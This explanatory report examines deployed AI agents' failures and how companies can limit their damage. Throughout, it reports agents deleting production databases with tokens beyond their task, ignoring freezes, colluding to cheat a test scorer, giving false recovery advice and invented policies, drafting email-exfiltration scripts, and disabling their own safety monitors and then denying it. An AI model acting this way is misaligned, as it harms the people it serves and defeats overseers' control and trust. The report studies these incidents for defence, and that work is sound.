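Reports since October have added more cases. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases on 9 October, in which its agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Mawson reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. We would need to know how many runs gave an agent the opportunity to upload such images to calculate a rate from these 53 cases.

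A survey by Salt Security, which Cross also describes, gives a proportion of people rather than of agent runs. Nearly half of the security and technology professionals who responded had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. This is compatible with a low failure rate per run. A company that makes 100,000 independent runs a year has an even chance of at least one failure if its agents fail once in about 144,000 runs. For a company that makes 1,000 runs, an even chance implies a failure rate of about one in 1,400. The survey also counts suspicions, and some of those will be wrong.

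### Scheming or malfunction

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the agents' aims in these incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their 698 incidents "scheming-related", a label that covers incidents with either misalignment or concealment, but not necessarily both. They believe some incidents involved both, though usually on a small scale. For example, the chatbot Grok repeatedly claimed over several months that people were reviewing a user's suggestions, when no such process existed. But they accept that many of the more severe harms, such as deleted databases, may have happened because an agent misunderstood its instructions or failed to foresee the consequences.

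In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan argue that agents behave like the genies of folklore, who grant a wish literally rather than as the wisher intended. On this view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do what OpenAI had asked and had no malice to detect. Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring the gap between what people say and what they mean, so that developers can compete to reduce it.

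METR's findings, published a month later, fit this explanation poorly. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that followed these instructions literally would have stayed within the test. METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only a high score for itself.

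The agents understood the rules they were breaking, so the attack was not an ordinary malfunction. They also acted deceptively, although in the cases METR examined they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. But their stated aims mostly concerned passing the test, so the attack doesn't show that they consistently pursued goals across many situations, as Apollo Research's definition of scheming requires.

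The evidence of malfunction is better for more routine incidents. Researchers at Texas A&M University recreated reported incidents as 108 offline tests, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金*, a Japanese news report. For each test, they built a second version without the suspected cause to check whether that cause produced the damage. In 62 of the tests there was no attacker, and the agents overlooked ordinary traps, such as a payment in the wrong units or a test that shared its database with the live system. Five leading models repeated the original failures at rates of up to 30%. Like the rates from the Hugging Face attack, these apply only once the dangerous conditions are in place.

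Some cases remain hard to classify, even for the developer. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After losing part of its working memory, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. The scripts look like preparation for theft. OpenAI suspects they were a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, but is not sure.

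In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the 2026 incidents as "significant loss of control events". That description depends only on whether people could direct and stop the agents, not on the agents' motives. Motives still matter for predicting the next failure, and The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what drove the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. If companies also recorded how many comparable runs ended without an incident, outsiders could calculate incident rates.

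The cause of agents' failures affects which of its own figures a company that uses them should watch. If most failures are misunderstandings, they should become rarer as instructions and models improve. But if agents knowingly break rules when they can't finish a task otherwise, the failure rate will depend heavily on how often the company gives them tasks they can't complete within the rules.

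## Agents that change live software systems

An agent deploying software may improvise when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past within the rules. The tools that release a company's software can usually delete its data too, so an agent that improvises with them can do lasting damage in seconds.

### From a change to a live service

A company usually keeps its code in a shared repository that records every version. A programmer edits a copy and proposes the change, software tests it automatically, and a colleague reads it. Once the colleague approves, a series of automated steps called a deployment pipeline builds the program and installs it. The pipeline usually installs the new version first in the staging environment, a copy of the service that customers don't use, and then in the production environment, which customers rely on. Careful companies release the new version to a few customers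 first and go back to the old one if errors appear.

Agents can now work at each of these stages. They write changes, repair the ones that fail their tests, review code, install new versions and investigate outages. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes one such agent at Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. The agent manages services, diagnoses failed deployments and proposes fixes to the code, and the customer must review any destructive step before it takes effect.

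These checks apply only to changes that go through the approved route. An agent with the right credentials can also send commands directly to the hosting company's API, the interface through which programs control its services. Pipelines use the same API, so the hosting company may not be able to tell whether a command came from a tested script or from an agent that is improvising.

Code is the easiest part of a service to restore, because the repository keeps the old versions. Reinstalling yesterday's program does not bring back the bookings that today's version erased. Some common actions are much harder to reverse:

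| Action | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Installing a faulty version | Reinstalling the previous one |
| Deleting a database or the storage that holds it | A recent backup kept somewhere else |
| Removing a column from a database | A backup, plus work to merge in newer records |
| Deleting the only key to encrypted data | Nothing works |
| Publishing a password | Changing it before anyone uses it |
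| Publishing customers' records | Nothing works once someone has copied them |

Whether a deletion is permanent depends on the system around it. Staff at Britain's Ministry of Justice found data missing from an online service at 9:00 a.m. one day in April 2025 and had restored it from a backup by 11:35, according to the ministry's *Incident reports*. Until April 2026, Railway customers who deleted a storage volume (a virtual disk) through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Agents mostly work through the API, so they usually could not undo their deletions.

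### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

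1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a long password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses.
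4. The token also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single command naming a volume, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds.

Accounts differ on how much access PocketOS had given the agent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. Crane describes a task in staging and a token the agent was never meant to use. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a token in a file the agent can read gives the agent access whether or not anyone intended it to.

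Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. If he needed the token to manage web addresses for the live service, limiting it to the production environment might still have left it able to delete the production database.

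### What PocketOS recovered

In his post of 25 April, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it and resumed work with large gaps in its data. That Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild those records from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

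Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Abdelwahab says the customer got back "all their data". Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, missed this and on 4 May still described the three-month-old backup as the final outcome. But he also obtained Railway's explanation for much of the delay: a support engineer had thought a colleague was already handling the case.

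Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up backups, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. This is hard to reconcile with Railway's replies to other customers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had any copy, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In May, another customer received an automated reply from Railway's support, in *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, that Railway had no internal copies unless the customer had switched backups on. It is not clear why PocketOS fared better, and a company in the same position should not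 count on the same outcome.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and extended it to the backups. But in August 2026, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and advised customers to export separate copies.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Many news reports presented this as a confession.

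The reply is more text from a language model, generated after the event in answer to an accusing question. When asked why it did something, a model can reread the text of the session, including any reasoning the software has kept, but it has no separate memory of its motives. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane showed his screen, warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened. The interviewer also asked Crane whether he had questioned the agent in the original session or in a new one, where it would have had even less of the record to draw on.

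Some of the reply can be checked against the session log, which should show whether anyone requested a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. The log cannot confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging, because a model that never considered the question could have produced the same sentence afterwards. A better test, of the kind Anthropic used on Mythos 5, would be to rerun the agent many times from just before the deletion, in a harmless copy of the system, with the volume clearly labelled as production in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume about as often with the label as without it, a mistaken guess would not explain its behaviour.

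The agent's reply may overstate which rules it broke. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. Crane and ServiceNow both treat the rule as a ban on destructive actions in general, which is probably what its writer meant. The literal wording is narrower, which is easy to overlook because the agent accepted all the blame.

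### Deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and AWS

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, a statement that deserves the same caution as the one at PocketOS. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back, which appears to have been untrue. A user who believed this might have abandoned recoverable data, so an agent that has caused a loss is a poor source of advice on recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

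Another case involved Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases according to a written description. Chandler reports that in March 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code to build a website that shared infrastructure with his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, deleted the platform's production database. Amazon Web Services, which hosted the database, restored the data within 24 hours. Terraform can display a plan of its changes before carrying them out. Grigorev concluded that he had removed the last safety check by letting the agent handle both steps.

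AWS reportedly suffered an outage in December 2025 linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Futurism attributes it to an in-house AI tool that unexpectedly deleted a whole coding environment, and RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, reports that the outage lasted about 13 hours. Amazon has denied that the AI was at fault. Outsiders would need the session log and a list of the agent's permissions to judge. If someone had given the agent more access than its task required, both accounts could be partly right.

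We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has counted the runs in which an agent changed a live system without trouble. Larger collections have the same problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, identifies 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 incidents at companies. It confirmed damage in 137 of them, including 65 in which the damage came from deleted data.

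### A fault tree for the PocketOS case

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the conditions that can produce it. Where several conditions must all hold, we multiply their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, the chance is one minus the chance that none occurs. The tree below covers one year at a company with a set-up like that of PocketOS, and all the probabilities are invented:

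- The company permanently loses its live data. This requires both:
  - It has no usable backup outside the volume: 50%
  - It loses the live volume. Either of these is enough:
    - A fault at the hosting company destroys the volume: 0.2%
    - A deletion takes effect. This requires both:
      - Nobody stops or reverses the deletion in time: 80%
      - Someone or something orders the deletion. Either of these is enough:
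        - A person or script names the wrong volume: 1%
        - An agent orders it. This requires all three:
          - The agent tries to delete a volume to get past an obstacle: 20%
          - It can find a token that allows this: 50%
          - The volume it chooses is the live one: 20%

Multiplying the probabilities of the three agent conditions gives a 2% chance per year that an agent orders a deletion. Mistakes by people and scripts raise the yearly chance of a deletion order to just under 3%, and the chance of one that takes effect is about 2.4%. Including faults at the hosting company, the chance of losing the live volume is about 2.6% a year. Half the time there is no other backup, so the chance of permanent loss is about 1.3% a year, or about once in 80 years.

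We can now remove each condition in turn:

| Condition removed | Chance of losing the live volume | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Any one of the three agent conditions | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistakes by people and scripts | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Faults at the hosting company | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Deletions that nobody can stop or reverse | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Lack of a backup outside the volume | 2.6% | 0% |

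Having a backup elsewhere reduces the chance of permanent loss the most, whatever probabilities we choose, because permanent loss happens only when there is no working backup elsewhere. A backup that worked 95% of the time would cut that chance from 2.6% to about 0.13%. A backup stored only on the volume itself would not help, so a company that relied on one would still face the full 2.6%.

But the backup does not prevent the interruption. PocketOS appears to have recovered its data, so its lasting harm came mostly from the days without it. Delaying deletions would have done more to prevent that interruption. In the example, the delay cuts the chance of losing the live volume from 2.6% to 0.2%.

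A better model helps less than either measure. If the agent became ten times less likely to attempt a deletion, the chance of permanent loss would fall only to about 0.6%, because people, scripts and the hosting company could still destroy the volume. A better model would help more if the invented figures assumed that the company's staff almost never made such mistakes, because the agent would then account for more of the risk.

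The calculation also assumes that the conditions are independent, which may not be true when systems share an account. In 2024, although no AI agent was involved, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that copies in other regions did not help and that only a backup with another company saved the data. If one token can delete both the database and its backup, a company should treat them as a single copy.

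### Whether the infrastructure or the agent was at fault

ServiceNow argues that the architecture was to blame at PocketOS and that the model "didn't fail". The best evidence for blaming the infrastructure is that a Railway customer, antjanlaban, lost a production volume through the same API command and mentioned no agent. Railway's API offered no protection against a mistake that people also make. Grigorev drew a similar conclusion from his own case. He added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, and none of his precautions involved changing the agent.

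But the model seems to have failed too. During a routine task in staging, it responded to a login problem by finding a token nobody had given it for that task and using it to delete a volume. An employee who did this would be in serious trouble, even if the company should have locked the token away. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", and Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts had used the same API for years. Unlike a script, which sends the commands its programmer wrote, an agent may try anything its credentials allow, so it can expose weaknesses that had long been harmless.

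All the parties have an interest in where the blame falls. ServiceNow sells controls for agents, and Railway benefits if attention stays on its customer's AI. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but his own company had left a powerful token in an ordinary file and had no recent backup with another provider. He is right, though, that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard. David Gerard, a critic of the AI industry whom Chandler interviewed, makes the same point about guardrails that consist of extra instructions "pleading with the bot".

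The deletion required both the agent's decision and weaknesses in the infrastructure. Engineers should fix the infrastructure first because the repairs also protect against human error and can be tested. They can try to delete a spare volume with the agent's token and see whether the system refuses, but no comparable test can show that an agent will never attempt the deletion.

Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents it studied. This is plausible if the agent cannot confirm them itself, but someone first has to recognise which actions are irreversible. After an agent misused one of Railway's commands, the company added a delay to that command. The delay protects a customer's volumes, but it would not help if an agent with the same token published the database's password.

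## Agents that answer customers

A customer-support agent handles far more requests than a deployment agent, and strangers write most of the text it reads, though it usually can't delete a company's database. It may explain a policy, look up an order, issue a refund or change a customer's account. According to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), people could use Meta's support assistant to report scams, find out why Meta had removed their content, and reset passwords. Resetting a password for the wrong person can give a thief control of the account, which is more serious than wasting someone's time with a poor explanation of why a post was removed.

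Most of a support agent's failures cost little, and they happen often enough for a company to budget for them. The risk of a large loss comes from the few powerful actions the agent can take and from its exposure to the public. Unlike a deployment agent, which takes instructions mainly from the company's engineers, a support agent has to consider requests from anyone, including people who want to deceive it. An attacker can try to manipulate it directly in a chat, without having to hide a prompt injection in a document.

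*When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026) observes that many customer requests are straightforward, but a meaningful share involve fallback instructions, changes to the company's records, or goals that depend on each other. For example, a customer may want to return one item and exchange two others, but only if the exchange saves money.

### Consistency and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of how agents handle such requests. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the records of a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, the software checks whether the records match the one outcome the policy allows and whether the agent gave the customer any information they needed. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, such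 as by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

Customers with the same problem should get the same result, so the researchers also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at one task succeed, averaged over all the tasks. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with the same probability s, then:

pass^k = s^k

An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of succeeding 1,000 times in a row. To raise that chance to 99%, it could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

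Because some tasks are harder than others, the researchers estimate pass^k separately for each task and then take the average. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Estimating pass^1000 this way would take at least 1,000 attempts at each task.

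An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time can still have a high pass^1000 if its failures are concentrated in a few tasks. If it always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others, its pass^1000 is 99.9%, but it fails every customer who needs help with that task.

In 2024 the best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts, was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been about 2%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

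Developers have long since replaced those models, but their kinds of failure are still worth knowing. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o failed. It gave wrong information or filled in a detail incorrectly in 55% of them, took the wrong kind of action in 25%, and completed only part of the request in 19%. When they removed the written policy, its success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points in the airline tasks but by only 4.4 in retail. It had apparently handled most retail requests by common sense, which would be a problem for a shop with unusual rules.

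Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench in their 2026 study, which found low consistency in all 15 models tested. Other researchers use a successor, τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports pass^k on τ²-bench only up to k = 4, which is too few attempts to reveal rare failures. If every task were equally hard, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would have a pass^4 of 96%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would have 99.6%.

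*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a version of τ²-bench with 278 tasks. By the rule of three, an agent that completed each task four times without a failure could still fail as often as once in 370 attempts, even if the attempts were independent.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to its airline and retail tasks, and had Claude Opus 4.6 play the customer, a role originally played by GPT-4. Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. If one task in 100 has the wrong answer recorded as correct, a perfect agent will score 99%.

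### False policies at Air Canada and Cursor

In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt spent 1,630 Canadian dollars on two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

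In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way.

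Air Canada took 89 days after the conversation to admit that the chatbot's words were misleading. A delay like this can make a rare error expensive. Suppose that every day an airline's agent answers 50,000 questions and gives 20 customers the same false advice. Its failure rate is only one in 2,500, but after 89 days it will have misled 1,780 people. If each is entitled to as much as Moffatt was, the airline will owe about $1.2 million.

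In April 2025, customers of Cursor, the coding tool later involved in the PocketOS deletion, found that switching devices logged them out. One asked why and, eWeek reports, received an email from "Sam" saying that each subscription covered only one device. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Cursor had no such policy and that Sam was an AI system. Customers posted the answer online, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

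A Cursor employee corrected the answer on Reddit about three hours after the first post, according to dev.ua. The company could respond quickly because the complaint was public. If the customer had believed Sam and cancelled without complaining, Cursor might never have learned of the error. Some users also complained about the lack of transparency, since a customer who knew Sam was an AI system might have checked its answer before acting on it.

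In both cases, a false statement was enough to cause these losses without any tool use, because customers relied on it when they bought a ticket or cancelled a subscription.

### Stolen Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, people took over Instagram accounts they didn't own by asking Meta's AI support tool for help. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a bug in separate code that should have checked these requests, and says the AI tool worked as intended.

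The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. The true number may be lower. Meta called its figure for Nebraska an upper bound because some who logged in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek reports that the hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora, and that thieves reportedly sold many of the accounts.

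The Maine notice dates the breach to 17 April, but Meta did not discover it until 31 May, when it switched off the tool. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem resolved.

If Meta's explanation is right, a more reliable model might not have prevented the thefts, because the surrounding software failed to block the thieves' requests. Testing with honest customers might not have revealed the problem either, because they would have asked for access only to their own accounts. The thieves still couldn't log in to accounts whose owners had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

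τ-bench also divides responsibility for rules between the software and the agent. Its software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the baggage allowance for itself. An agent that gets the allowance wrong may cost an airline the price of a suitcase, so the airline can reasonably leave that to the agent. Checking who owns an account is too important to depend on the agent's judgement.

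### The case for tolerating cheap errors

For most support tickets, it costs less to compensate customers for errors than to prevent every one. The invented support agent from earlier fails on one ticket in 1,000 and loses $20 each time, an average of two cents per ticket. If people checked every answer at $1 each, the company would spend $50,000 a day to save at most $1,000, and less than that because the checkers would miss some errors. It would do better to refund customers promptly and add something for their trouble.

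This argument assumes that customers get their money back. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and still had to wait 15 months and go to a tribunal to recover $650. A customer with less patience or no screenshot might have given up, and the airline would have recorded no loss.

Errors in the customer's favour can also go unnoticed, because few people complain about a refund that is too large. A company that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate its agent's failure rate. It needs to check a random sample of all conversations and refunds.

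### Which actions can tolerate one failure in 1,000

The cost of one failure doesn't tell a company enough, because the same failure may happen many times before anyone notices. A rough estimate is:

loss before discovery = cost of one failure × failures per day × days until someone notices

The table applies this to common support actions. The rankings are a matter of judgement, and a bank might rank the actions differently from a shop.

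| Action | Cost of one failure | When someone notices | Is one failure in 1,000 tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a simple question to a person | A few dollars of staff time | Immediately | Yes |
| Giving the wrong delivery date | Annoyance and another message | Within days | Yes |
| Issuing a small refund | At most the refund limit | At the next audit, if the customer gained | Yes, if the company also limits the daily total |
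| Explaining a policy | Nothing to hundreds of dollars | Hours to months | Only if the company finds repeated errors quickly |
| Cancelling or changing a booking | The price of a replacement, or a missed trip | Perhaps not until the day of travel | Only if a replacement is cheap and available |
| Showing a customer's records to someone else | A loss of privacy that nobody can reverse | Perhaps never | No |
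| Giving someone access to an account | Everything in the account | Hours to weeks | No |

The value of the transaction matters as well as the type of action. An agent that mistakenly cancels an order for a water bottle causes little harm, because the customer can order another. But if it cancels a flight to a wedding, the flight may be full by the time the customer finds out. A company might therefore let its agent cancel cheap orders on its own but require a person to approve cancelling an expensive trip.

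An agent that can read records but not change them can still reveal a customer's address or medical history to a stranger. The company can't undo that disclosure as it could a mistaken refund, and if it happens in a private chat, the affected customer may never find out.

Account access needs the strictest limit. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 daily tickets come from people asking to get back into an account. If the agent failed once in 1,000 requests, it would let the wrong person in about 180 times a year. For this to happen only once in ten years, the agent could fail no more than once in about 1.8 million requests. By the rule of three, the company would need about 5.5 million test runs without a failure to support that claim. Even those runs would be weak evidence if attackers sent requests unlike the ones in the test.

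Some minor actions become serious when they make a more harmful one possible. For example, a wrong delivery address is easy to correct until the agent sends a $2,000 laptop there. A company should therefore judge each action by the most harmful thing someone could do next, including through the company's other systems.

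## Limiting the damage of failures that remain

A company that cannot make its agent reliable enough for a dangerous action can still limit what each failure costs. Its expected loss in a year is:

expected loss = n × p × e × L

The expected loss is n × p × e × L, where n is the number of runs and p is the failure rate per run. The term e is the share of failures that take effect before anyone stops or reverses them, and L is the average loss from each of those. For the hypothetical deployment agent, this gives 146,000 × 1/10,000 × 2% × $2 million, or $584,000. A company that rents its model has little control over p, but it can reduce e and L through the systems around the agent.

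Suppose a delay on deletions lets engineers reverse nine out of ten of the disasters, and a backup cuts the cost of each of the others from $2 million to $200,000. The expected loss falls to $5,840 a year, although the agent fails as often as before. The main measures are:

| Measure | Term it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | e and L | Set-up work, and tasks the agent can't finish |
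| Delayed deletion | e | Storage, and slower deletion when someone wants it |
| Separate backups | L | Storage and regular restore tests |
| Spending and rate limits | L | Delays when demand is unusually high |
| Confirmation outside the agent's reach | e | Waiting time and reviewers' attention |
| Staged release and rollback | L | Slower releases |

### Permissions, delays and backups

Narrow permissions can make some failures impossible. At PocketOS, for example, the agent could not have deleted the volume if the token it used had only allowed it to manage web addresses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the agent's project. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project would have prevented much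 of this, but sandboxes also blocked legitimate work, such as running tests and building programs. Some users responded by switching protections off. One disabled Cursor's delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reports involved damage that nobody could fully repair. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can undo its own changes but can't make them permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted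 users less.

YoloFS protects files on the user's machine, not a database at a hosting company. It also can't undo the leak of a password, so it asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file.

A separate backup limits the loss to the data that changed since the last copy, as long as the agent's credentials don't give it access to the backup. Programmers often rely on Git to recover old versions of their code, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project may be able to delete.

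### Spending limits, confirmation and staged release

Spending limits help most when the same failure repeats. Suppose the support agent normally issues $40,000 in refunds a day, until a faulty policy document makes it refund $20 on all 50,000 tickets. Without a limit, the company pays out $1 million. If its payment system stops the agent at $60,000 a day, the company can't lose more than that. But if a warehouse fire delays thousands of orders, customers who deserve refunds will have to wait until someone raises the limit.

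Confirmation means a person must approve an action before it happens. The request should go through a system the agent can't alter, and it should show what the action will do, not just the agent's description of it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. The tool automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to staff through Slack. If the deployment agent sent 10% of its 400 daily releases for approval and each waited 15 minutes, the waits would total ten hours a day.

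In a staged release, a company gives a new version of its software to a few customers first. A fault that would cost $100,000 an hour across all customers costs about $1,000 if only 1% of them have the new version and engineers roll it back after an hour. Staged releases work only for faults that appear quickly, and they also delay urgent security fixes. A company can introduce a new agent in the same way, by giving it a small share of the work first.

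### When two checks share a blind spot

Companies often use several safeguards together. Suppose one check misses 5% of an agent's failures and another misses 2%. If they are independent, the share that both miss is:

5% × 2% = 0.1%

Now suppose that 1% of failures defeat both checks for a shared reason, perhaps because both rely on a log that the agent can edit. If the checks are still independent for the other 99%, the share that both miss is:

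1% + 99% × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

The joint miss rate is now eleven times higher. Adding a third check that relies on the same log and misses 10% of the other failures would only reduce it to about 1.01%, so the company would do much better to protect the log.

Agents can also disable the checks themselves. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October. In one, a user told an agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. In the other, an agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI did not know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. An agent should therefore not have permission to change its own monitor.

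Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one attempt to keep two checks independent. A probe scans what the coding agent reads and warns it about possible injected instructions. A separate classifier then decides whether to allow each potentially risky action. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Hostile text that misleads the agent therefore doesn't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence the classifier's decision. However, the classifier may lack useful context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made up its name.

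In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But attacks succeeded only about 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's two checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the checks add.

### Why most alarms are false

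When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms, so companies that monitor agents automatically face the same problem as testers who use automatic graders.

Suppose an agent fails in 1,000 of a million runs. A monitor that catches 95% of failures will flag 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 good runs, it will raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 9% of its 10,940 alarms will be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 912 hours to check them all, and would still not see the 50 failures the monitor missed.

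| Failures in a million runs | Good runs wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10,940 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 10,094 | 1% |

The last row shows that making the agent ten times more reliable barely reduces the number of alarms but makes each one much less likely to indicate a real failure. To keep alarms useful, a company has to reduce its monitor's false alarm rate as its agent improves.

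Some monitors have false alarm rates much higher than 1%. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that decide whether a coding agent's actions break a company's rules. With 23 rules in force, the models interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

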